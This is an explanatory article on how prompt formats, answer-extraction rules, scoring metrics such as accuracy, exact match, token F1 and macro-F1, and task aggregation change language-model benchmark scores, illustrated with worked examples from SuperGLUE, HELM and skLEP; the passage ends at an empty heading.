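# How output formats and scoring metrics shape what a multi-task language-model benchmark measures

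## What goes into a multi-task benchmark score?

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, according to probabilities it learned in training. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions, each with a correct answer called the reference answer. A multi-task benchmark, or benchmark suite, combines several of these collections and usually reduces the results to one headline number per model, which determines the model's place on a leaderboard. *GLUE* (2018) combined nine English sentence-understanding tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) followed a little over a year later with eight harder tasks, after the best system on GLUE had scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), tested 30 models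 on 16 core sets of questions, which it calls scenarios.

A multi-task benchmark score depends on the evaluation procedure as well as the model. Somebody chooses the questions, the wording of the prompt, the rule for reading the answer, the metric and the method of combining the tasks, and changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) observes that people nevertheless often read the headline number as a stable measurement of what a model can do. There is no standard procedure yet. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open for comment until the end of March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

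### From a question to a headline number

Berriche and colleagues, who audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write the procedure as a chain of functions, one inside the other:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. P turns each item of the dataset D into a prompt. I runs the model m on the prompts under chosen settings, E finds the answer in each output and scores it, and A combines the item scores into the benchmark score S(m). Each function takes the previous one's result as input, so an early choice affects every later step. E covers both answer extraction and the metric, which are worth treating separately, so there are six steps in all, counting the dataset.

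The multiple-choice question comes from COPA, a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect. The premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the model must pick the cause, either the sun was rising (1) or the grass was cut (2). The short-answer question comes from *skLEP* (Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine Slovak tasks. In English, the question is which school Jozef Murgaš attended in Banská Bystrica, and the reference answer is "at the gymnasium", meaning an academic secondary school.

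The dataset's reference answer contains the word "at" because the phrase appears that way in the accompanying passage, and the model's output will have to match it.

The evaluator then writes the prompt, which can list both COPA alternatives with their numbers or show only the premise and the question. For short answers, evaluators usually show the model some solved examples first. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a slimmer successor to HELM, put five before each question when they fit. Some chat-style models still added conversational text around their answers, so the team instructed those models to follow the format of the examples.

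The model then generates its answers. The evaluator sets how much randomness to allow, which character sequences end the output, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may produce. Suppose the model correctly answers the first question with "The cause is alternative 1." and the second with "Murgaš attended the gymnasium." With a limit of four tokens, the first output would stop before the digit.

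The next step is answer extraction. A rule that looks for the first digit finds "1" in the first output, but a stricter rule that accepts only single-digit outputs finds nothing. For the second question, a simple rule returns the whole sentence. In their own standardised runs, Berriche and colleagues used a model grader for both extraction and judging. This is a second language model that decides whether the output agrees with the reference answer.

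The metric then turns the extracted answer into a number. Accuracy is the share of items that the model answered correctly. Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the reference answer after text normalisation, which removes case differences, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for short answers it gives partial credit for words that the output and the reference answer share. The COPA answer counts as correct. A teacher would have given the Murgaš answer full marks, but it scores 0 under exact match, since "murgaš attended gymnasium" is a different string from "at gymnasium", and 0.4 under F1, since one word overlaps.

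The last step is to combine the task scores. COPA, one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, has 500 test questions, so one right answer adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's COPA accuracy. SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally, so the same answer adds 0.025 points to the overall score. HELM Lite instead uses mean win rate, which is the fraction of comparisons in which a model beats another model on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The 0.4 for Murgaš therefore changes a model's mean win rate only if it helps raise the model's average on that scenario above another model's.

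### Letting the model write, or comparing probabilities

Both questions above went through generative scoring: the model wrote something and a rule then read it. Multiple-choice questions allow a shortcut, log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives the usual formula, a sum over the tokens of the option:

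log-likelihood(option) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the option with the score closest to zero counts as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option, "The sun was rising.", a log-likelihood of −9.4 and the incorrect option, "The grass was cut.", −9.2. The model gets the item wrong. But every additional token adds another negative term to the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide the sum by the option's length. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test covering more than 100 languages, divides by length in bytes (one byte per character in plain English text) when it scores models that have not been trained to follow instructions. The first option is 19 bytes long and the second 18, so the scores become −0.495 and −0.511, and the same model gets the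 item right.

Evaluation software often computes both versions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) prints a configuration file for the ARC-Easy science questions that lists one accuracy based on the plain sums and another based on the sums divided by byte length. A published "accuracy on ARC-Easy" could be either of these.

The prompt also matters. The example used the cloze formulation, in which the options do not appear in the prompt and the evaluator scores each full answer text as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, uses letters so that the length of the answer texts cannot bias the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness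 Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that cloze has a different advantage: the order of the options cannot influence the choice, because they never appear together.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, gives three reasons to prefer log-likelihood scoring over generative scoring. Log-likelihood scoring generates no text, so no extraction rule can misread an answer such as "The correct answer is (c)". The scores are the same on every run, while generated text can vary with the sampling settings. And the order and phrasing of the options should have less influence. The first two reasons hold up well. The third depends on the formulation, because if the prompt lists the options, their order can still influence the probabilities. The experiments in *Measurement Artifacts* include each lettered list twice, once in the released order and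 once reversed.

The main practical objection to scoring with probabilities is that many companies do not release their models' probabilities. Liang and colleagues dropped two kinds of measurement from HELM Lite for that reason. *Global PIQA* accordingly uses cloze scoring for base models, which only continue text, and generative scoring for models trained to follow instructions. This is sensible, but comparing the two groups then also means comparing two procedures. Neither method gives every model a higher score. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues measured 86.6% for Gemma-4 with log-probabilities and 45.7% with generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively. They conclude that neither method is better overall, since each measures a different interaction between model and evaluator.

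### Which tasks use which metric

Most suites need more than one metric because their tasks require different kinds of answers. SuperGLUE's CommitmentBank task (CB) has three classes, one of them rare, so Wang and colleagues score it with both accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A question in MultiRC can have several correct answers, and they score both the individual options and the complete set. The table lists the metrics that Wang and colleagues chose for SuperGLUE, Liang and colleagues for HELM's core scenarios, and Šuppa and colleagues for skLEP.

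| Suite | Tasks | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (2019) | BoolQ, COPA, RTE, WiC, WSC | Accuracy |
| | CB | Accuracy and macro-F1 |
| | MultiRC | F1 over all answer options, and exact match on each question's set of answers |
| | ReCoRD | Token F1 and exact match |
| HELM core scenarios (2023) | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Identical strings |
| | BoolQ, IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT | Exact match after text normalisation |
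| | NaturalQuestions (with and without the source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC | Token F1 |
| | MS MARCO, two versions | RR@10 and NDCG@10, which reward a search ranking for putting relevant documents near the top |
| | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences with a reference summary |
| skLEP (2025) | Textual entailment, inference, hate speech, sentiment | Accuracy |
| | Part-of-speech tagging, two name-recognition tasks, question answering | Macro-F1 |
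| | Sentence similarity | Pearson correlation with human ratings |

Liang and colleagues reserve "exact match" for identical strings and call the comparison after text normalisation "quasi-exact match". They also use "accuracy" for every metric in the HELM rows, so a HELM accuracy on a summarisation task is a count of shared word pairs.

Two benchmarks can use the same dataset and metric but measure different things. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, appears in both SuperGLUE and HELM, and both score it by the share of correct answers. The systems on the early SuperGLUE leaderboard were typically fine-tuned, or trained further on each task's own examples, and they returned one of the permitted labels. HELM prompts its models and compares what they write with the reference answer. A model that replies "Yes, it is" to a BoolQ question would get no credit under that rule, a mistake that a classifier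 with only two possible outputs cannot make. Šuppa and colleagues still fine-tune every model they test, so their scores depend much less on how answers are extracted from a model's text.

Metrics can also differ in the score that guessing gets. *GLUE* scores most of its tasks by accuracy, but it uses the Matthews correlation coefficient for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. That coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gets 0. On COPA, which offers two alternatives, guessing gets about 50% accuracy. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, found that GLUE, SuperGLUE and two multilingual suites, XTREME and XGLUE, all use different metrics for different tasks and then take a simple average of the scores.

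### Telling the metric's effect from the model's

Two procedures can give every model a different score and still rank the models in the same order. Studies therefore also report rank correlation, which measures agreement between two orderings on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). For example, one metric might rank four models A, B, C, D and another might rank them A, C, B, D. Kendall's tau is based on the order of each pair of models. The two metrics order five of the six pairs the same way and one differently, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on how many places each model moves between the rankings, and here it is 0.8. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient each study reports before comparing figures across studies.

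A correlation below 1 does not prove much on its own, because rankings also vary by chance. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, used the HELM results of 37 models and repeatedly drew new random samples of the benchmark's examples. Models next to each other in the ranking often changed places, even when each sample was as large as the full benchmark. If two neighbours swap places under a new metric, the change may therefore be no more than chance, but a move of five places is harder to explain that way.

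In a rescoring study, researchers keep the models' existing outputs and change only a later step, such as the extraction rule or the metric. In a regeneration study, they change the prompt or the generation settings, and the models answer again. Berriche and colleagues label each of their analyses as one or the other, because only rescoring isolates the effect of the changed step exactly. When the stored Murgaš answer is rescored, its score moves from 0 under exact match to 0.4 under F1, and only the change of metric can explain the difference. If the evaluator had instead added "answer in one word" to the prompt, the model might have written "gymnasium" or named the wrong school. The new score would then combine the instruction's effect on the model's behaviour with its effect on how easily the answer could be matched.

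A paper's label for its experiment does not always show whether it rescored existing outputs or collected new ones. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with six scoring schemes from education, including one that lets a model answer until it is correct, on 31 models and three multiple-choice datasets. Many of the schemes change the models' ranks more than rewording the ordinary instructions does, a comparison that is a good control for prompting noise. But each scheme has its own instructions, so the models answer again and the change in ranks cannot be attributed to the metric alone. New answers are appropriate here because the schemes are meant to test other abilities. *Measurement Artifacts* uses "rescored" to include a switch from cloze to lettered options, which changes the prompt and so makes the model compute new probabilities. The same experiments also replace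 the sum of an option's token log-probabilities with their mean, which is rescoring in the strict sense because it reuses the same probabilities.

Rescoring can use only the text the model wrote, so if the token limit cut an output off before the answer, no extraction rule or metric can recover the answer.

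## How do accuracy, exact match and F1 turn the same answers into different numbers?

Suppose a task asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the test set holds 10 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones. One model answers "harmless" every time. A second model finds 8 of the 10 toxic comments but also flags 12 harmless ones. Accuracy ranks the first model higher, at 90% against 86%, even though it finds no toxic comments. Macro-F1 ranks the second model higher on the same answers, at 0.73 against 0.47.

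### From four counts to F1

Metrics for classification, the sorting of items into fixed classes, start with counting. The evaluator calls one class positive, here "toxic", and counts four kinds of answer: true positives (TP, toxic comments that the model flagged), false positives (FP, harmless comments that it flagged), false negatives (FN, toxic comments that it missed) and true negatives (TN, harmless comments that it left alone). The detector has 8, 12, 2 and 78 of these. The formulas are:

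accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which for the detector is 8/20, or 0.40. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the detector flagged, which is 8/10, or 0.80. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.53. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that flagged all 100 comments would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

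F1 weights precision and recall equally, even when one matters more for the application. A cautious model that flags only five comments, four of them correctly, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40. The detector has the same two figures reversed, so both models have an F1 of 0.53. A moderator who must not miss a threat would prefer the detector, while one who worries about silencing harmless users would prefer the cautious model.

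The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so the score depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. The detector leads the constant model 0.53 to 0 when "toxic" is the positive class, but the constant model leads 0.95 to 0.92 when "harmless" is.

Software often makes this choice without notifying the user. According to the documentation of *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the function by default returns the F1 of class 1 only. *Metrics* in LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used package for testing language models, calls that function with the default setting. The harness numbers the answer options from 0, so the positive class is whichever option the task's author listed second.

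### Averaging over classes

To avoid choosing a positive class, the evaluator can treat each class as positive in turn and combine the results. Micro-F1 adds up the counts of all classes before applying the formula, while macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores:

micro-F1 = 2 × (sum of TP) / (2 × (sum of TP) + sum of FP + sum of FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + F1 of class 2 + … + F1 of class n) / n

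The detector's F1 is 0.53 on "toxic" and 0.92 on "harmless", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.73. The constant model's F1 scores are 0 and 0.95, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

Micro-F1 usually gives the same number as accuracy. When each item has one label and the model gives one label, every wrong answer is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the correct class. Summed over all classes, false positives and false negatives therefore each equal the number of errors. With C correct answers and E errors, micro-F1 is 2C / (2C + E + E), which simplifies to C / (C + E), the formula for accuracy, so reporting both metrics on such a task adds no information. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives the proof.

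The equality does not hold when an item can carry several labels, as a news article can have several topics. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that scored a micro-F1 of 41.6 but a macro-F1 of only 10.9 (out of 100) on Reuters articles, because it always assigned the common topic "earn". A method that judged each topic separately raised macro-F1 to 38.2 but left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

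Weighted F1 is another variant. It averages the class scores in proportion to the number of items in each class. Opitz found that an additional error can sometimes raise weighted F1, and could find no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. Two other metrics complete the comparison. Macro recall is the average of the classes' recalls. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which GLUE uses for its grammaticality task, is, for two classes:

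MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

| Metric | Constant model | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, and micro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| F1 with "harmless" as positive | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 with "toxic" as positive | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Macro recall | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MCC | 0 (the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0) | 0.50 |

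Only the top two rows favour the constant model.

Unlike accuracy, classification F1 is not an average of item scores, so the effect of correcting an answer depends on its class and on all the other answers. Correcting any answer would raise the detector's accuracy by one point. Its macro-F1 would rise by 2.6 points if it caught one of the two comments it missed in the rare toxic class, but by only 1.2 if it withdrew one of its 12 false alarms.

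Reversals like this one also occur between real models. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022) compared T5, a language model from Google, with T0, a version of T5 trained further on many tasks written as prompts. Both had 3 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. The tasks included AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five lettered options, and CraigslistBargains, where the model reads a negotiation between a buyer and a seller and says who won.

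| Task | Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | T5 | 24.41 | 12.74 |
| | T0 | 18.90 | 15.04 |
| CraigslistBargains | T5 | 44.89 | 16.47 |
| | T0 | 33.42 | 18.45 |

T5 has higher accuracy than T0 on both CraigslistBargains and AQuA, but lower macro-F1. Orlanski plotted the models' choices and found that T5 heavily favoured a few of the options, while T0 spread its answers more evenly. He attributes T5's higher accuracy to luck, since the options it favoured were common among the correct answers. This explanation is persuasive for CraigslistBargains, where the classes are real outcomes. On AQuA, however, T0 scored below the 20% or so expected from guessing among five options, so its higher macro-F1 mostly reflects a more even use of the letters A to E and isn't evidence that it was better at algebra.

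### Two formulas with one name

"Macro-F1" itself is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in the literature under that name. Averaged F1 is the one above: compute F1 for each class, then average. The F1 of averages reverses the steps, averaging the precisions and the recalls over classes first and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages:

F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)

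For the detector, precision is 0.40 on "toxic" and 0.975 on "harmless", with a mean of 0.69. Recall is 0.80 and 0.87, with a mean of 0.83. The F1 calculated from these two means is 0.75, while the mean of the two per-class F1 scores is 0.73. The constant model gets 0.47 with either method.

A gap of two points is modest, but Opitz and Burst proved that it can approach 0.5, always in favour of the F1 of averages. In one of their examples, with 100 items of class a and 10,100 of class b, the classifier labels all 100 a's correctly but also labels 10,000 of the b's as a. It is right on 2% of the items, and its F1 is 0.02 on each class, so averaged F1 is 0.02. Class a has perfect recall with almost no precision, and class b has perfect precision with almost no recall. Mean precision and mean recall are therefore both 0.505, and so is the F1 of averages. If the same 10,000 errors fall evenly,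 5,000 in each direction, both formulas give 0.02. The F1 of averages thus favours classifiers that lean strongly towards one class, which is the fault people usually hope macro-F1 will expose.

The authors also simulated 1,000 two-class datasets with a 95 to 5 split and a classifier that guessed at random. The F1 of averages reached about 0.56 and averaged F1 about 0.41, and Spearman's rho between the two was only 0.69. In their simulations with milder imbalance, the formulas differed by at most two percentage points. They recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they use.

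Macro-F1 is still ambiguous despite this advice. scikit-learn averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, while *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview article, defines macro-F1 as the F1 of averaged precision and recall. Opitz cites a team in a 2023 competition on identifying human values in arguments that did not know the organisers used the second definition, and so trained and validated its system for a different metric.

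### Answers outside the label set

The formulas so far assume that every answer is one of the permitted labels. A language model that writes its answers can reply "maybe" to a yes/no question. Accuracy counts that as one wrong answer, but the effect on macro-F1 depends on a software setting.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". On the first half it says "yes" 45 times, "no" 4 times and "maybe" once. On the other half it says "no" 45 times and "yes" 5 times. Its accuracy is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.90 on "yes" and 0.91 on "no". When scikit-learn averages F1 across classes, it includes by default every label that appears in either the reference answers or the model's outputs, so "maybe" becomes a third class. No reference answer is "maybe", so that class has no true positives and an F1 of 0. The single "maybe" therefore lowers the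 average by 30 points, to (0.90 + 0.91 + 0) / 3 = 0.60. The evaluator can prevent this by passing the function a fixed list of labels.

The penalty depends on how many different stray strings the model writes, not on how often it writes them. Ten "maybe"s would add one zero to the average, just as one "maybe" does. If the model had instead written "maybe", "unclear" and "perhaps" once each on questions it got wrong anyway, the average would cover five classes and macro-F1 would drop to 0.37, while accuracy would stay at 0.90.

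*Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) tested fine-tuned models that assign topics to texts. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote labels outside the permitted set for only 100 of 39,172 test examples, about 0.26%, but those outputs contained 29 different invented labels, more than the 22 and 17 from the smaller models. Most were plausible, such as "shipping-issue". If an evaluator counted each invented label as a separate class in a scheme with 100 real labels, these few outputs would lower macro-F1 by more than a fifth.

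Other evaluators handle unlisted answers differently. HELM's *Metrics* documentation page counts an output outside the known classes as a negative prediction for every class. The correct class gains a false negative, no class gains a false positive, and the output does not create a new class. The page strongly advises users to supply the list of classes, because the software otherwise builds it from the correct answers and can miss a class that never occurs among them. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, a study of five models sorting news articles into four topics, use a harsher rule that adds a false positive and a false negative to every class when their software cannot read an output. They call this equivalent to a random wrong answer, but an ordinary wrong answer adds only one false positive and one false negative in total. They also compute a diagnostic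 score that leaves out unreadable outputs, and warn that it may be biased because the failures may concentrate in certain classes.

| Treatment of the one "maybe" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Extra class with F1 of 0 (scikit-learn's default) | 0.60 |
| False positive and false negative for every class (Dwivedi and Soni) | 0.89 |
| Negative prediction for every class (HELM) | 0.90 |
| Left out of the calculation | 0.91 |

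The last three rows are close together because they differ only in how they score one answer. They would differ more if a model often answered outside the permitted labels. Under HELM's rule, micro-F1 also no longer equals accuracy, because an answer outside those labels adds a false negative but no false positive. Here micro-F1 is 0.905 and accuracy is 0.900.

Log-likelihood scoring avoids the problem, because the evaluator compares only the permitted labels and one of them must win.

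### Exact match and token F1

Questions with short free-text answers have no classes to count. They are usually scored with the procedure from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced exact match and token F1 along with a reading-comprehension dataset of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. Token F1 uses the same formula as classification F1, but it is computed separately for each answer, and the benchmark score is the average over all answers.

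Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* contains the whole procedure in a few dozen lines. The script first applies text normalisation, which here also collapses extra spaces, to the output and the reference answer, and then checks whether they match exactly. For token F1, it splits both strings at the spaces and counts the words they share. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both. Then:

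precision = shared words / words in the output

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a question has several reference answers, the script scores the output against each and keeps the best score for each metric. Unanswered questions score 0.

If a model answers "The capital of France is Paris" and the reference answer is "Paris", exact match is 0. Text normalisation removes "the", which leaves five words in the output. One of them matches the reference, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. If a model gives the wrong date "12 July 1989" and the reference is "12 July 1998", two of the three words match. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.67, so the wrong date gets twice the F1 of the correct answer about Paris.

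| Output | Reference answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | Paris | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 July 1989 | 12 July 1998 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | Nearly | 0 | 0.67 |
| not guilty | guilty | No | 0 | 0.67 |

Token F1 can give the same score of 0.67 to an answer with the wrong year, a correct answer phrased differently, and an answer that reverses the verdict, because it counts every shared word equally. An answer can easily match a date's day and month but miss the year, which may be what the question was asking for.

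If an output of n words contains the whole reference answer of r words, its F1 is 2r / (n + r), so extra words lower the score. For a one-word reference, a five-word output gets 0.33 and a twenty-word output gets 0.10. For a ten-word reference, a twenty-word output still gets 0.67. Answering in full sentences therefore lowers a model's F1 far more on a dataset of names and dates than on one of longer phrases.

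Exact match and F1 are both more lenient when a question has several reference answers. The Slovak question about Jozef Murgaš's school had the single reference "at the gymnasium", so the bare answer "gymnasium" would get an exact match of 0 and a token F1 of 0.67. If the dataset had also listed "gymnasium", both scores would be 1. The sentence "Murgaš attended the gymnasium" would still get an exact match of 0, and its F1 would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. Because the script keeps the best score across references, adding references can raise scores but never lower them, so two datasets with different numbers of references per question are not equally strict.

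Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two additional crowdworker answers for each question in SQuAD's development and test sets. This let them estimate human performance by scoring one person's answer against the others'. Humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They attribute the mismatches mostly to phrases that one person included and another left out, rather than to real disagreement about the answer. An exact match score of 77% on this dataset therefore does not mean that a reader got 23% of the questions wrong.

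The metrics suited SQuAD, the dataset they came with, because every SQuAD answer is a segment of the passage. SQuAD uses that format partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. A system that only selects a stretch of the passage cannot add "The capital of France is" unless the passage contains those words. Models that write their own answers can always add such words, yet HELM scores several question-answering tasks with the same token F1.

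Different kinds of errors can also produce the same average token F1. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions perfectly and the rest with unrelated words averages 0.67. So does a model that gets only the year wrong in every three-token date. On exact match, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0, so it is worth reporting both metrics, as SQuAD's script does.

### Which metric suits which task

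Researchers rarely explain their choice of metric. Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent classification tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Only 23.8% gave a formula for the metric, and 10.9% gave what he considers a sensible argument for it. A further 14.3% gave a weak argument, typically that the classes were imbalanced, and 73.8% gave none or appealed to what is standard. Accuracy is the default elsewhere in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to search conference papers on two-class problems and found accuracy in about 56% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Every other metric appeared in fewer than a quarter.

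Accuracy estimates the probability that the model gets a random item from this dataset right. It is the natural choice when the dataset has the same mix of classes as the intended use and all errors are about equally bad. The estimate holds only for that mix, so the constant model's accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 on a test set with as many toxic comments as harmless ones.

Benchmark designers who choose macro-F1 usually cite class imbalance. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 25 tasks on climate texts, uses it because some datasets have as many as 20 labels and skewed distributions, so frequent labels would otherwise dominate the result. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested language models at sorting Germans' free-text survey answers into categories, gives a related reason: ordinary F1 can mislead if a model tends to pick the most common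 category. It also leaves the category "missing" out of the average as not meaningful. Both are good reasons for macro-F1, because researchers who study rare survey answers need a score that drops when the model ignores them. Dwivedi and Soni also cite imbalance, but their largest class has 58 of 200 articles and their smallest has 43. For a model that handles all four topics about equally well, macro-F1 and accuracy would be almost the same.

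Even so, macro-F1 does not treat classes strictly equally, as Opitz shows. Each class has the same weight in the average, but a class's precision depends on how many items of other classes there are to mistake for it. If the detector is given 90 toxic comments instead of 10, and still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 13% of the harmless ones, its macro-F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.83, although it is no better at recognising either kind of comment. Macro recall is 0.83 in both cases. Macro recall equals the accuracy the model would have if all classes were the same size, so it suits cases where nobody knows how common each class will be in use. Macro-F1 favours models that do well on every class and whose predictions also match the class frequencies in the dataset.

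For multiple-choice questions, Kurfalı and colleagues use accuracy and reject F1. They argue that the letters A to E are arbitrary, so "B" is not a meaningful class that a model could recognise well or badly. This is right as far as the model's knowledge goes, since shuffling the options would change each letter's F1 without changing the questions. F1 over letters can still reveal a model that keeps choosing the same letter, as T5 did on AQuA, but it is a poor headline score.

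For short answers, exact match works best when the answer has one natural written form, such as a number, a name or a year, and the prompt asks for nothing else. It never gives credit to a wrong date, but it also gives none to correct answers that are written as full sentences, run long or use an equivalent spelling. Token F1 suits answers that people could reasonably start or end at different words, as SQuAD's crowdworkers did. It works badly for dates, quantities and negations, where a single word decides whether the answer is right.

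The choice of metric matters most when systems score close together. Opitz rescored 37 systems from a 2017 SemEval task on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, the average of the recalls on each class, and two systems tied for first with 68.1. The fifth-place system scored 66.9 but had the highest accuracy of the top eight, 66.4 against 65.1 and 65.8 for the winners. It was also far more even across the three classes, with recalls of 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8, while one of the winners had 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2. With margins this small, chance could also account for part of the order, but more data would not settle whether an even system is better than an uneven one with a slightly higher average.

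Opitz declines to name a best metric. He advises researchers to state the formula, compare the mix of classes in the data with the mix they expect in use, and report more than one number, for example accuracy and macro recall, plus the recall of each class when there are few classes. If there is no strong case for a single metric, he suggests that organisers name several winners.

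## How does the required form of the answer change what is tested?

The prompt determines what kind of answer a model can give, and the metric scores that answer. Evaluators can ask the same question in at least four forms, and a model that does well in one can score near chance in another.

### One question in four forms

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses the example of a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

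| Form | The prompt contains | The evaluator looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice formulation | The question and the options, lettered A to D | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" |
| Cloze formulation | The question only | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations |
| Hybrid | The question and the lettered options | The probabilities of "A. basalt", "B. iron" and so on, in full |
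| Free text | The question, with or without the options | Whatever the model writes |

In the multiple-choice formulation, the model has to match an answer such as "iron" to its letter. Small models and models early in training often can't do this, even when they have the relevant knowledge. But the list of options helps a model that lacks this knowledge, because it can rule out some options and guess among the rest.

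In the cloze formulation, the prompt doesn't list the options, so the model doesn't have to answer with a letter but also can't use the options as hints. Based on the question alone, it has to give "iron" a higher probability than the other materials. Some questions make little sense this way. The original wording asks "which of the following materials" without listing any, and an option such as "none of the above" has no meaning.

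The hybrid adds the log-probability of the letter to the log-probability of the text after it. If a model always copied the listed text after choosing a letter, the second term would be close to zero for every option, and the hybrid would give the same answer as the multiple-choice formulation. If a model doesn't copy reliably, the result also depends on how natural each option sounds, much as it does in the cloze formulation.

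Free text is closest to how people use these models. It lets the model reason before it answers, but the model also has to write an answer the evaluator can read.

### Correcting for length and for unusual words

As the COPA example showed, plain log-likelihood favours short options, and dividing by length can change which option wins. Gu and colleagues compare four scores:

uncorrected = ln P(option | question)

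per token = ln P(option | question) / number of tokens in the option

per character = ln P(option | question) / number of characters in the option

prior-corrected = ln P(option | question) − ln P(option | "Answer:")

The last formula corrects for options that are improbable because of their wording, whatever the question. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath" as opposed to "Bathtub". The formula subtracts the option's prior, which is the log-probability the model gives it after a bare "Answer:". The result measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

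Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Whirlpool bath", and the model gives it a log-probability of −7.0, against −3.0 for "Bathtub". "Bathtub" has the higher uncorrected score and also the higher score per character, at −0.38 against −0.47 (counting the space before each option, as Gu and colleagues do). But if the prior log-probabilities are −16.0 for "Whirlpool bath" and −9.0 for "Bathtub", subtracting them gives corrected scores of 9.0 and 6.0, and the model gets the item right.

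Gu and colleagues tried all four scores on 15 base models and ten datasets. Dividing by characters gave the best result for every model on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The prior correction was best for every model on OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions. They therefore fixed one method for each dataset, and the fixed choice was never more than 1.1 percentage points worse than the best one. Length corrections can still have arbitrary effects. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, dividing by characters slightly favours "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no", and this happened to raise the score for some models.

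### The same model at 79% and 30%

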